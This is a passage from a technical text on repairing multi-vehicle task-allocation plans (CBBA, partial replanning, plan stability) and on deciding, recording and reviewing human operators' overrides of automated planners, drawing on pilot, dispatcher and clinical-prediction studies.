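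When F loses a task, it also releases every task it won after that one, regardless of the order in which it will do them. Losing X therefore reopens Y, even if F is already flying toward Y. If F loses Z, it releases nothing else, but if it loses W, it releases all four tasks. Under diminishing marginal gain, a vehicle wins its highest-bid tasks first, so an operator reopens the most work by taking away a vehicle's most valuable task.

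### Keeping every task or dropping them all

With no reset, the vehicles keep their tasks and bid only on the open ones, as in the local run used to estimate costs. This is the fastest repair, but vehicles with full bundles cannot take part.

This method also tends to put urgent tasks too late. Buckman (2018), in *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks*, shows why for a score in which a task loses value the longer it waits. If a vehicle inserts a new task into its path and thereby delays all later tasks by a time $\delta$, its bid is

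$$\text{value of the new task} \; - \; (1 - \lambda^{\delta}) \times \text{value of the later tasks},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of its value that a task keeps after one unit of time. Say tasks keep 95% of their value per minute, and an operator adds a task that is worth 60 points if the vehicle does it first. That would delay tasks worth 200 points by five minutes, at a loss of about 45, so the bid is only 15. If the vehicle does the new task last, 17 minutes later, the task is worth 25 points and delays nothing. The vehicle therefore puts it last, and an operator who wanted it done immediately has to wait.

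With a full reset, every vehicle empties its bundle before it bids. A valuable new task then enters the bundle early, when there are few other tasks to delay. Buckman and colleagues prove that if the set of tasks stays the same, the vehicles reach the same greedy plan with or without resets. Once the team has agreed on the first tasks of that plan, a vehicle that drops its share of them still has the highest bid on each and wins them back in the same order.

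Adding a task removes this protection. The greedy plan for 81 tasks can be completely different from the plan for 80, so a full reset may reassign every vehicle just to add one task.

### CBBA with partial replanning

Buckman and colleagues developed CBBA with partial replanning as a compromise. Each vehicle releases only some of its tasks, always starting with the ones it won most recently, and then bids on these along with the new task. Releasing tasks from the middle of a bundle, or those with the highest bids, could produce bids that no longer diminish, in which case the vehicles might never agree on an assignment.

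The team can choose what to release in two ways. Each vehicle can drop the same number of tasks from the end of its bundle, or the team can drop the tasks with the lowest winning bids overall. The team-wide choice has a better guarantee. If the vehicles have already agreed on a plan, the lowest bids belong to the tasks that the greedy procedure assigned last. All the higher bids still stand, so the vehicles only have to repeat the end of the auction. With $n$ released tasks and one new task, Buckman proves that they need at most

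$$(n + 1)\,D$$

rounds. For a mission with 80 tasks and a network diameter $D$ of 3, the limits are as follows.

| Repair | Tasks released | Most rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 0 | 3 |
| Partial replanning | 24 | 75 |
| Full reset | 80 | 243 |

Designers can also start from the time available. If the team has 2 seconds, each round takes 0.05 seconds and the diameter is 4, there is time for 40 rounds. That is enough for ten tasks, the new one and nine released ones.

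Releasing an equal number of tasks from each vehicle does not have this guarantee. One vehicle's only task may be the most valuable in the mission, and releasing it may force the team to repeat the whole auction.

In the three-vehicle example, a partial reset earns as many points as a full reset. The lowest winning bid is B's bid of 1 on task 2. If B releases that task when the operator sends A to task 3, B moves to task 1 for 9 points and C takes task 2 for 5. With A's 2 points, the team earns 16. The partial reset works well here because the vehicle that released its task could earn much more on another one. In a larger mission, the vehicle with the lowest winning bid may not have such an alternative.

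The limit of $(n+1)D$ rounds applies to a new task that arrives after the team has agreed. A forced assignment can disrupt more of the old plan, because it can remove a vehicle from a task near the start of the greedy order. When A leaves task 1, it reopens the first task the procedure assigned. By Buckman's reasoning, the number of rounds depends on the earliest task the team reopens, so the limit here is no lower than for a full reset.

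### What the simulations found

Buckman and colleagues tested the repairs on eight simulated aircraft with 80 tasks in 100 random layouts. In each mission, eight new tasks arrived one after another. Partial replanning released 24 tasks, either three from each aircraft or the 24 with the lowest bids.

A full reset took the most rounds, no reset took the fewest, and the team-wide release fell in between. Releasing three tasks from each aircraft took fewer rounds than a full reset on average, but just as many in some missions. Partial replanning raised the score more than no reset did, and nearly as much as a full reset. The aircraft had room for more tasks in these missions, so the test left out the situation where skipping the reset works worst, which is when the best vehicle for a task has no room for it.

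Buckman also tested the repair methods while tasks kept arriving. In one run, the team using full resets went about three seconds without an agreed plan, because each new task interrupted the negotiation over the previous one. With partial replanning or no reset, the team reached agreement before the next task arrived.

A full reset doesn't always produce the better plan, because it is still a greedy method. In 3,000 further simulations with one new task each, the quality of the no-reset plan ranged from 50% below to 50% above that of the full-reset plan. Skipping the reset worked best where the greedy method did badly, such as when the new task was far from all the others.

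Buckman proposes a quick test to predict whether replanning is worthwhile. Each vehicle calculates how many points it would gain by adding the new task to its present path, and how many it would gain from the task if it had nothing else to do. The team then divides the highest gain for an existing path by the highest gain for a free vehicle. If these are 30 and 36 points, the ratio is 0.83, and replanning would probably improve the plan little. If the first gain is only 18, the ratio is 0.5, and the team replans. In missions where the ratio was above a threshold of 0.75, plans made without a reset were about 95% as good as those made with a full reset, and their quality varied much less than before.

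A vehicle with a full bundle can take part after a smaller change. In Buckman's method, it offers to drop its lowest-bid task and subtracts that bid from its bid on the new task. Suppose drone F holds its original four districts and a new one is worth 35 points to it. F offers to give up Z, worth 10, and bids 25. If F wins, Z goes back to the team, and another full vehicle may drop a task to take it. These exchanges could lead to a full replan, so the team can allow them only for the new task. An operator's order to a full vehicle could work the same way, with the station showing which task the vehicle would drop.

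The team can also limit which vehicles bid on an urgent task. In another of Buckman's methods, the vehicle that discovers the task calculates how much time is left for negotiation and includes only the vehicles that its messages can reach in that time. Once the winner has locked in its tasks, the rest of the team starts a full replan. Ten simulated vehicles in a ring assigned an urgent task much faster this way than with a full reset. However, the full replan is only delayed, so vehicles far from the urgent task can still change course when the operator has no reason to expect it.

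### Putting a price on changed vehicles

To choose between a higher score and a steadier plan, designers need to decide how much a change is worth avoiding. If each changed vehicle costs $\lambda$ points, the two repairs in the three-vehicle example are worth

$$16 - 3\lambda \quad \text{with full replanning}, \qquad 6 - 2\lambda \quad \text{with B kept in place}.$$

Keeping B in place is better only if $\lambda$ is above 10, which is the highest score for any single task in this example (A's score for task 1). A change can cause problems that the score leaves out. A ground crew may be waiting for a particular drone, and the operator has to learn the new plan. Bertuccelli and colleagues warn that continuous reassignment can lead to more human errors. Designers would need strong evidence of such problems before they gave up 10 points to avoid reassigning one vehicle.

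The number of changed vehicles is also only one possible measure of plan stability. When F lost district X, three drones changed (F, G and H), but only two districts (X and V) got a new drone, provided that H won its other tasks back. Neither count includes changes to the order in which F visits its districts, although a team on the ground might notice those first.

Chen and Deng (2026), in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning*, count changed tasks rather than vehicles. Their planner assigns robots to install the parts of a timber frame while people work alongside and may install or remove parts without telling it. If $T_t$ is the set of parts that are ready for installation at step $t$ and $\Gamma_i^t$ is the group of robots assigned to part $i$, the distance between two successive plans is

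$$d(P_t, P_{t-1}) = \left|\{\, i \in T_t \cap T_{t-1} : \Gamma_i^t \neq \Gamma_i^{t-1} \,\}\right|.$$

The planner keeps its plan until the cameras show a change that the robots' own work cannot explain. It then chooses the feasible plan with the smallest distance from the old one. Parts that have only just become ready don't count toward this distance, since no earlier plan included them. In tests on a frame with 27 parts, the planner kept the assembly going through various human interventions.

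This rule doesn't use scores, so in the three-vehicle example it would keep B on task 2 and earn 6 points, however many points the alternative offered. That may matter little when building a timber frame, where any robot that can lift a part will do, but the rule could lose many points on a mission where vehicles differ widely in how well they suit a task.

Designers who want a compromise could add a switching penalty to the planner's score, but in CBBA, applying it once per changed vehicle can break the condition of diminishing marginal gain. Suppose a vehicle loses 10 points as soon as it takes on any new task, and two new tasks are worth 12 and 11 to it. It bids 2 on the better one. The penalty doesn't apply again, so it can then bid the full 11 on the other, for which it would have bid only 1 before. Rising bids like these can keep the vehicles from ever agreeing.

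A fixed bonus for each task that a vehicle keeps from the old plan avoids this, because the bonus stays the same whatever else the vehicle holds. But the greedy method can still choose a plan with a lower total. When A goes to task 3, B compares 9 points for task 1 with 1 point plus the bonus for task 2. With a bonus of 9, B stays where it is, and the team's total is 6 points plus the bonus, or 15. Moving B would have earned 16 without any bonus. B keeps its task once the bonus exceeds 8, but this gives the team a higher total only when the bonus exceeds 10.

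A control station with its own copy of the planner can avoid both problems by having the planner produce several complete plans, then counting the changed vehicles in each and subtracting the penalty.

### Plans that keep changing

Vehicles may change tasks repeatedly, which engineers call churning. Buckman describes how this happens when new tasks arrive faster than the team can replan. Vehicles that wait for agreement never start work, while vehicles that don't wait may travel to tasks a teammate has already finished.

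Bertuccelli and colleagues trace churning to noisy sensors. If a camera's images don't clearly show a target's type, the target's score changes from one image to the next. A planner that reacts immediately will change assignments in response to this noise, and in the extreme case the assignments never settle. The researchers extend CBBA to make it less sensitive to noise.

In the three-vehicle example, a noisy reading that adds only two points to task 2 makes A swap tasks with B. When the next reading removes those points, CBBA proposes to swap them back, and both vehicles turn around, even though the plan they are leaving is worth 26 points under the original scores and the one they are returning to is worth 19. A station could prevent the swap back by rescoring the current plan and rejecting any replacement that scores lower. Requiring a minimum gain for every changed vehicle would also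 stop swaps that are only slightly better. Averaging several readings would help too, but it would delay the response to real changes in a target's value.

Another safeguard is to freeze the tasks that vehicles are about to start. In Buckman's simulator, a vehicle must lock in its next task before it starts traveling, by entering an infinite bid that no teammate can beat. It does the same for tasks it has finished, so that no other vehicle repeats them. If the team has not yet agreed on a plan, the vehicle waits. Waiting delays the work, and Buckman chose vehicle speeds that were slow compared with the negotiation.

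A freeze should stop the planner from reassigning a task, but the operator should still be able to do so. In the earthquake scenario, ground robot A might lock in the delivery and set out for the unstable building just before the operator learns of the danger. A's bid is then infinite, so the operator's bid of 11 for drone B cannot beat it. The station therefore needs a separate command to unlock A's task, which it should send before telling B to take over.

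### Operators who reject the repair

Measures of plan stability do not show whether operators accept the planner's repair. Ramchurn and colleagues observed acceptance directly in a 2015 study of 40 participants, 26 of them computer science undergraduates, who worked in 20 pairs. In each pair, one person planned for six simulated drones while the other watched the camera feeds, and together they had at most ten minutes to find and label 20 hidden targets.

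Every pair did four runs. In two, the planning operator assigned all tasks by hand. In the other two, the max-sum planner proposed an allocation, which the operator could change by restricting a drone's options. With each method, all six drones kept working in one run, and three dropped out at unpredictable moments in the other.

| Average per run | By hand | With max-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Manual assignments, no losses | 27.4 | 5.7 |
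| Manual assignments, with losses | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Reported workload, no losses | 28.9 | 35.2 |
| Reported workload, with losses | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Tasks completed, with losses | 2.6 | 5.9 |

With max-sum, operators made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average in runs where drones dropped out, and significantly fewer in runs where none did.

The evidence that pairs completed more tasks with max-sum is weaker. When drones dropped out, pairs completed more than twice as many tasks with max-sum, but the difference across all tasks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). It was significant for visits to a single point (p = 0.041) but not for searches of a region (p = 0.163). The results with max-sum also varied widely (mean 5.9, standard deviation 8.1), so a few very productive pairs may account for much of the gain. When no drones dropped out, the two methods did not differ in the number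 of tasks completed.

Ramchurn and colleagues had also expected pairs to find more targets with max-sum when drones dropped out. The allocation method made no significant difference (p = 0.642), nor did it affect the number of targets found per task. One reason may be that, although a better allocation lets the drones cover more ground, a person still has to spot the targets in the images.

Operators reported a higher workload with max-sum than without it when nothing went wrong, and a slightly lower one when drones dropped out. Supervising a planner's proposals is itself work, and it seems worthwhile mainly when the operator would otherwise have to rebuild the plan.

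Some of the apparent effect of losing drones may come from fatigue. Half the pairs started with manual planning and half with max-sum, but under each method the run without losses always came first. Performance declined over the session, which Ramchurn and colleagues attribute to fatigue. The study also compared only planning with and without max-sum. It did not compare ways of repairing a plan, so it cannot show whether operators would have preferred a repair that reassigned fewer drones.

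Operators sometimes reject a repair. In the study, some participants replaced one drone with another, disagreed with how max-sum reassigned the rest, and changed those assignments by hand as well. In interviews, participants complained that the planner had no information about their priorities and did not avoid areas they had already searched. One said of the planner, "it's right most of the time but it's not perfect".

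Some participants also made the repairs more predictable by sending two drones to an important area. If one dropped out, max-sum would pass its task to the one nearby. This used an extra drone, but it let the operator decide in advance which drone would take over.

The planning operators may have missed other changes. They sometimes helped their partners label targets on the other screen, where they could not see the plan. During that time, max-sum could reassign drones when one was lost or a task was completed. A station could mark every drone whose task has changed since the operator last looked at the plan.

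Repeated editing can also incur a larger penalty than the operator expects. Suppose the operator in the three-vehicle example sends A to task 3, sees the planner move B to task 1, and orders B back to task 2. The first order incurs a penalty of 3 points and the correction adds another 10, even though the operator sees the correction as only returning B to its earlier task.

Each such correction also leaves the planner with less to decide. Once the operator has assigned both A and B, the planner has only one vehicle and one task left, so it can no longer adjust the rest of the plan to compensate. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that planners should give operators more control over the kind of plan they propose, instead of producing one plan and inviting changes to it. For the order to A, the station could offer both repairs at once, one scoring 16 points with three vehicles changed and the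 other scoring 6 points with B left alone. The operator could then see, before sending any order, that keeping B on task 2 lowers the score by 10 points.

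## Deciding whether an override is worth its cost

An operator who knows that sending A to task 3 lowers the score by 3 points still has to decide whether to send it. The decision depends on whether the reason for sending it is a limit or a trade. A limit is a restriction that the operator has no authority to weigh against the score, such as a law, a rule of engagement or a safety prohibition. In a trade, the operator accepts a lower score in return for something the score doesn't measure.

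### Limits

If a plan breaks a limit, the operator should change it no matter how many points the change loses. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the armed aircraft could attack a target only after the operator had confirmed it as hostile and approved the weapon release, however many points destroying it would earn. A station should also reject any order that breaks a limit, whatever benefit the operator expects from it.

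The score is still useful for choosing among the plans that comply. Suppose a regulation keeps A away from task 1 in the three-vehicle example. The 26-point plan complies because it assigns A to task 2. If the regulation also keeps A away from task 2, the best remaining plan is the 16-point one, with A on task 3. The operator should then choose that plan without asking whether the regulation is worth 3 points.

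Some rules look absolute but have exceptions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe several kinds of constraint on airline routes. A plane cannot land on a runway that is too short, and federal regulations require it to keep a certain distance from other planes and from thunderstorm cells. Over the continental United States, 33,000 feet is reserved for eastbound flights, but air traffic control may let a plane fly west at that height if there is no eastbound traffic. Smith and colleagues call a constraint like this "soft". The pilot must still follow the altitude rule until a controller agrees to waive it. A control station for uncrewed vehicles could list, next to each restriction, who is allowed to lift it.

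An operator may also know what a limit is but not whether it applies. Suppose engineers in the earthquake scenario have banned heavy machines from every building they have marked as unsafe. If the operator sees the mark, ground robot A stays out. If the operator only thinks a wall is leaning, the ban may not apply, and the operator has to weigh the danger against the delay, as in any other trade-off. Whoever writes the ban can settle such cases in advance, for instance by treating every building as unsafe until an engineer has inspected it.

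### The rule for trades

For a trade, the operator needs five quantities, four of them in the same units as the score:

- $p$, the chance that the operator is right about the unmodeled factor
- $B$, the benefit of the override if the operator is right
- $H$, the harm it does if the operator is wrong, apart from the lost score
- $C$, the override cost
- $D$, the cost of disruption, such as a penalty for each vehicle whose tasks change

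The override is worthwhile if

$$pB - (1-p)H > C + D.$$

The team loses $C$ and $D$ whether or not the operator is right, so only the benefit and the harm depend on $p$. Solving for $p$ gives the certainty the operator needs:

$$p > \frac{C + D + H}{B + H}.$$

Suppose task 3 is a visit to a farmhouse, and the operator has just heard over the radio that someone there is injured. Only A carries a medical kit, which the score does not take into account. The operator judges that getting the kit to an injured person would be worth 12 points. Sending A scores 3 points less than the current plan and does no other harm if the report is false, so the override is worthwhile only if the operator is more than 3/12, or 25%, sure that the report is true.

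| Assumptions for sending A to task 3 | $C$ | $D$ | $H$ | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the current plan | 3 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Each of the three changed vehicles costs a point | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| The kit is also missed elsewhere if the report is false | 3 | 3 | 4 | 63% |
| B has to stay on task 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 | Not worthwhile at any certainty |
| Compared with the best plan | 10 | 0 | 0 | 83% |

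In the row where B stays on task 2, the order loses 13 points for a benefit of 12, so even a confirmed report doesn't justify it. The planner's repair can therefore matter more than the operator's certainty. Before rejecting an order because its loss exceeds its benefit, an operator should check whether the other vehicles could move.

If the override cost is negative, the operator may not need a factor outside the model to justify the override. Moving B to task 1 raises the score by 7 points, so it is worthwhile unless disruption and expected harm together exceed 7 points.

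The benefit is usually the hardest number to estimate. In the earthquake scenario, sending drone C instead of ground robot A lowers the score by 2 points. If the operator values avoiding a collapse at 200 points, the override breaks even at a 1% chance of collapse, but at 20 points the chance has to be 10%. It can be easier to start with how certain the operator is and work out how large the benefit would have to be. An operator who thinks the farmhouse report has a 50% chance of being right needs a benefit of more than 6 points to justify losing 3.

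### Which plan to compare with

To justify the same order to A, the operator needs to be 25% certain when comparing it with the current plan and 83% certain when comparing it with the best one. The right comparison is with the best plan the team could still adopt without the order.

If the operator has only seconds to decide, that is normally the current plan, because the vehicles will carry it out unless someone intervenes. An operator who is 50% sure of the report should send A, because the expected score is 16 + 6 = 22 points, compared with 19 for leaving the plan alone.

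If the station already shows the 26-point plan, the operator should choose it over sending A to the farmhouse unless they are more than 83% sure. Sending A still beats the current plan, but it is worth 4 points less than the 26-point plan.

Often the station could find a better plan, but the search takes time. Suppose the delay would lower the 26-point plan to 21. Sending A immediately is better if $16 + 12p$ is more than 21, so the operator has to be over 42% sure. With long bundles, the best plan's score may be unknown, but an upper limit on it still helps. Here the limit is 27 points, so sending A gives up at most 11. An operator who is more than 92% sure can give the order without waiting for a search.

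### Testing what the operator knows

The rule is only as good as the operator's estimates of $p$ and $B$. Five questions can help to find mistakes in them.

**Is the factor missing from the score?** Operators can easily count a factor twice. If they send A partly because it is close to the farmhouse, they give extra weight to a distance the planner has already included. The planner that Cummings and colleagues tested allowed for uncertainty about the targets' positions, but not about the vehicles' condition. Its plans therefore already accounted, at least partly, for the risk that a target had moved, but not for the risk of a faulty sensor. If half of the 12-point benefit is already in the score, the certainty needed rises from 25% to 50%.

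An operator's reason for an override may be specific to one case, such as a radio call about an injured person at a particular farmhouse that day. If the reason is a general belief, such as that people in farmhouses often need medical help, designers should test it and, if it is true, add it to the algorithm's score.

**Is the information recent?** An ambulance may have arrived since the call. If that lowers the chance that the kit is still needed from 60% to 20%, the order is no longer worthwhile. People can also lose track of how current their information is. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which some pilots planned the first part of a flight from a weather map that showed the forecast for an hour later, apparently unaware that it didn't show the current weather.

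A fact is a reason to override the plan only if it would change the choice of vehicle. Fog over the farmhouse might slow all three vehicles equally, and would then be no reason to prefer A. The injury wouldn't be a reason either if C also carried a medical kit, because C is already on its way there.

**Can someone check it in time?** Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the report is true. Sending A without checking is worth 18.4 points on average, less than the current plan's 19. If a phone call would settle the matter, the operator could send A only if someone really is injured, and the average rises to

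$$0.2 \times 28 + 0.8 \times 19 = 20.8.$$

The call is therefore worth making if the delay loses less than 1.8 points. It is worth most, 2.25 points, when the operator is 25% certain, which is the break-even point. At 90% certainty it is worth only 0.3 points, so sending A right away is probably better.

### Plans that people should have rejected

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's characteristics that there is a 90% chance he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to stick with the 90%, even if the formula has an excellent record, because broken legs are too rare to be included in it. The broken leg passes all five tests. A bridge that has just collapsed on a vehicle's only road is a similar case.

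Some failures are obvious from the result alone. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics* that algorithms that set prices by tracking competitors once listed a textbook at $23 million. In another case, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Anyone who glanced at those prices would have stopped the sales.

A poor plan can also look reasonable, and people may then accept it even though they know enough to reject it. Layton and colleagues studied 30 airline pilots, who had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. Each pilot worked through four simulated flights on which bad weather made a change of route necessary or worth considering. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool:

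- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times.
- In the constraints version, pilots could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- In the automatic version, the computer proposed a route at the start, and pilots could still use the other tools.

The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose that route, compared with three with the constraints version and one with the sketching version. Smith and colleagues, reporting on the same experiment, write that the automatic version led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as the sketching version did.

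This comparison is weak evidence because it included so few pilots. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least as large as one pilot against four would still occur by chance about 30% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. An earlier flight gives stronger evidence. In that flight, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took its suggestion, which passed close to a storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storm. The difference was statistically significant, although all these routes were acceptable.

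The pilots' comments suggest why. Those who sketched a route had to pick each leg on an enlarged map, where they saw how close the next leg came to the storm and then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and saw no problem. Layton and colleagues admit that they had not expected the forecast's uncertainty to matter on this flight either.

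The pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio had not simply trusted the computer. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several considered a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and chose the computer's route without examining it in the same way. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route. An operator may therefore compare several plans and still miss the one fact that should decide between them.

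Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, extended the research to 27 airline dispatchers. They conclude that if a computer makes a suggestion while a person is still early in their own assessment, it can affect how that person sees the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push the person toward a poor decision. If there is time, a control station could reduce this effect by asking operators what they have observed before showing them the planner's proposal.

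Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer present the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They caution that pilots might then overlook a better route that the computer had missed. For the farmhouse, a station could display the best plan with A on task 3 next to the best plan without that assignment.

### Changes that people should not have made

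The same experiment also shows the drawbacks of leaving people to plan for themselves. On a flight with a storm in the middle, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south around it, while 19 of the 20 others flew north. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer because of headwinds. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind map. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketching pilot took a detour around the storms that used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route.

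Research on clinical and statistical prediction has compared people with formulas much more widely. Grove and Meehl distinguish a formal method, which uses something like an equation or a table, from an informal judgment that a person makes "in the head". In a 1996 review, they found 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formal method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and people were more accurate in only eight.

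Bishop and Trout conclude in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* that formulas predict at least as reliably as experts, and usually more so, when both use the same evidence. One of their examples is a formula that accounts for 83% of the variation in auction prices of mature Bordeaux and predicts those prices better than expert wine tasters do.

The same-evidence condition matters because operators who override a planner usually believe they have more evidence. Grove and Meehl suggest that extra information and chance explain the eight studies in which people did better. But extra information often fails to help. In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted students' grades from their school record and an aptitude test score. The counselors had both numbers, as well as interviews and further test results, but predicted no better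 than the equation.

Psychologists have also let experts see a formula's prediction and depart from it. These experts have generally done better than experts without the formula, but worse than the formula alone. One explanation is that they see too many cases as exceptions to the formula. Suppose an operator sends A to task 3 in response to ten similar reports. Each override loses 3 points but gains 12 if the report is true. The overrides raise the team's total score if three of the reports are true, but if only two are, the team would have done better to ignore all ten.

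In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides at a retailer of car spare parts, which used a data-driven tool to decide which products to remove from its range. Merchants could override the tool because they might have information it lacked. Overall, the overrides lowered profits. They lowered profits for mature products but raised them for products whose sales were still growing, so a ban on all overrides would have given up those gains. A likely reason for the difference is that the tool had less sales history for the growing products, so the merchants' knowledge added more.

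### How far the evidence applies to vehicle teams

Researchers who compare formulas with experts check both against actual outcomes. A task-allocation algorithm's score may never have been checked this way, so a high score does not guarantee a successful mission. The record of statistical prediction is therefore a good reason to trust the parts of a score that someone has tested, such as travel times on familiar roads, but it is little help in deciding whether a survivor's delivery should count for 10 points or 100.

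Operators are also more likely than Sarbin's counselors to have decisive information. A counselor's impression from an interview is only loosely connected to a student's grades, but an operator who sees a power line across the road knows it will stop a ground robot. Many overrides rest on information between these extremes. If the operator merely feels that a drone is flying badly, the research on prediction is a reason to check its sensor readings before reassigning its work.

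Operators of vehicle teams are likely to share the pilots' difficulty with uncertain forecasts, since planners for these teams also often treat a single estimate as certain. The size of the effect is harder to generalize because each pilot planned for one aircraft, could take several minutes over each flight, and changed nobody else's route. An operator with a dozen drones has less time to examine each proposal, and an order to one drone can change the work of several others.

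Some direct evidence comes from an experiment with uncrewed vehicles by Cummings and colleagues, in which operators who changed about 30% of the planner's proposals found up to 50% more targets than a person who accepted every one. But that figure comes from the 9 of 31 participants who reviewed new plans when the system prompted them, and they were also the best performers. The experiment also did not score each change separately, so some changes may have made the results worse.

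The merchants' results suggest asking for more evidence to justify an override on routine missions than on new ones. If a team has patrolled the same harbor hundreds of times and the algorithm's designers have corrected the score along the way, the operator should have a specific, checkable fact before changing the plan. On the team's first flight over an earthquake zone, the score is mostly guesswork, and the operator's observations deserve more weight.

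## Reviewing overrides after the mission

Reviewers can assess after the mission whether an operator's overrides helped. Designers can also use the review to learn what to add to the planner's model, so that operators don't have to keep making the same change. Both tasks require information that the control station must save during the mission.

### What to record with each override

In *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn the unwritten rules behind human planners' changes to computer-generated routes. They had 48 months of weekly plans for about 110 log trucks in Canada, where planners had spent one to two hours a day adjusting the routes. But the planners had not always logged their changes or separated lasting rules from reactions to road closures and breakdowns, so the researchers couldn't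 learn the rules directly from the executed plans. Instead, they built artificial plans that obeyed five rules the planners had described to them.

A short record of each override would avoid this problem. The table shows the record for the order that sends A to the farmhouse at task 3.

| Entry | Example | Use in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Radio report of an injured person; only A carries a medical kit | Check whether the report was true |
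| Plan replaced | A1, B2, C3, with all positions and scores at that moment | Replay the plan in simulation |
| Predicted cost | 3 points against the current plan | Compare with the actual loss |
| Confidence | 60% | Check the operator's estimates over many overrides |
| Expiry | When an ambulance arrives, or after one hour | Separate temporary conditions from lasting ones |

The station can fill in the replaced plan and the cost automatically, so the operator only has to enter the other three items. The operator should record their confidence immediately, because people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An expiry time also ends orders that would otherwise stay in force after the vehicles lose contact.

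The confidence entry lets a reviewer judge the decision separately from its result. Sending A was worthwhile if the operator was more than 25% sure that someone was injured, so an operator who was 60% sure made a reasonable decision even if nobody was injured. Over many overrides, about 60% of the reasons given with 60% confidence should be true. If only 20% are, the operator is overconfident.

The station should also save the plans that operators approved and record whether the operators looked at each one first. Without these records, a reviewer can't tell what operators consider acceptable.

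### Why overridden plans look worse

Comparing the results of overridden plans with those of untouched ones is a misleading way to judge overrides because operators tend to intervene in difficult cases.

Suppose a team makes 100 deliveries, 20 of them over difficult ground. The planner's own plans would succeed in 90% of the easy deliveries and 40% of the difficult ones. The operator overrides only the plans for the difficult deliveries and raises their success rate to 60%, so 12 succeed instead of 8. A reviewer who compares that 60% with the 90% for untouched plans may wrongly conclude that the overrides did harm.

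Comparing only deliveries that look alike in the planner's data does not remove the bias. If an operator changed a plan because of a fallen power line that the sensors had missed, the data for that delivery look the same as the data for a delivery along a clear road. The bias can also favor overrides, because operators may change plans mainly in quiet periods, when they have time to study the plans and the mission would have gone well anyway.

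Research on judges who receive algorithmic advice has the same difficulty. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. The meta-analysts rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

### Replaying the replaced plan

A reviewer can use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the override. The reviewer loads the positions, tasks and weather from the record, then runs the plan with and without the override. Both runs should have the same random events, such as gusts of wind and lost messages, so that luck does not account for any difference in the results. The reviewer should compare mission results, such as when survivors received supplies, rather than the planner's score, which already favored one of the plans.

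The simulator may omit the same factor as the planner. In the earthquake scenario, the building can bear any weight in a simulator built from the planner's model. The replay will therefore always show ground robot A delivering the supplies safely and sooner than a drone would, which makes the override look like a mistake.

If engineers have inspected the building since the mission, the reviewer can add their findings to the simulator. Otherwise, the reviewer can run the replay again with different chances of collapse and report the chance at which the override and the original plan do equally well. Someone who knows about buildings can then judge whether the real risk was higher.

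It also helps to check the simulator against the plan that the vehicles carried out. If drone B arrived ten minutes later than in the simulation, the simulated time for A is also doubtful. However, a good match for B does not show that the simulator is right about the building, since no heavy robot went in.

### Letting chance decide which overrides take effect

Randomization removes the selection bias. When an operator enters an override, the station randomly carries it out or ignores it. The reviewer compares the overrides that took effect with those that did not. The operator wanted to intervene in all of these cases, so they are equally difficult on average in both groups.

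Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando in which they blocked people's changes to algorithmic prices. The first suggested that these changes can worsen commercial results, and that blocking them is desirable for products where the algorithm is likely to do particularly well. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries, including products whose prices people had not previously changed, so the researchers could estimate the overall effect of human intervention on the business. Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment with merchants also provides evidence that the effect of overrides can differ between products.

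An experiment that blocks some overrides is suitable for a vehicle team only when little depends on the result, such as when choosing which of two drones will photograph an empty field. The station must carry out every override that enforces a safety rule or a law. Operators should know about the experiment in advance, and the station should tell them immediately when it has blocked an order, so that they don't act as if it were in force.

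The comparison should cover the whole team, and it needs nearly 400 overrides in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% by the usual statistical standards. A single team may take years to collect that many, and the result may not apply to high-stakes overrides, which operators probably consider more carefully.

### Testing for information the planner lacks

Reviewers can also ask whether operators know something useful that is missing from the planner's data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for this. Let $X$ be the data available to the algorithm, $\hat{Y}$ the person's prediction and $Y$ the actual outcome. If the person adds no information, then

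$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

which means that among cases with the same data, the person's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes.

Suppose operators predict whether a ground robot's road is blocked, and someone later checks every road. The test has these steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical planner data, such as the same distance, terrain and weather.
2. Count the errors in the operators' predictions across all pairs.
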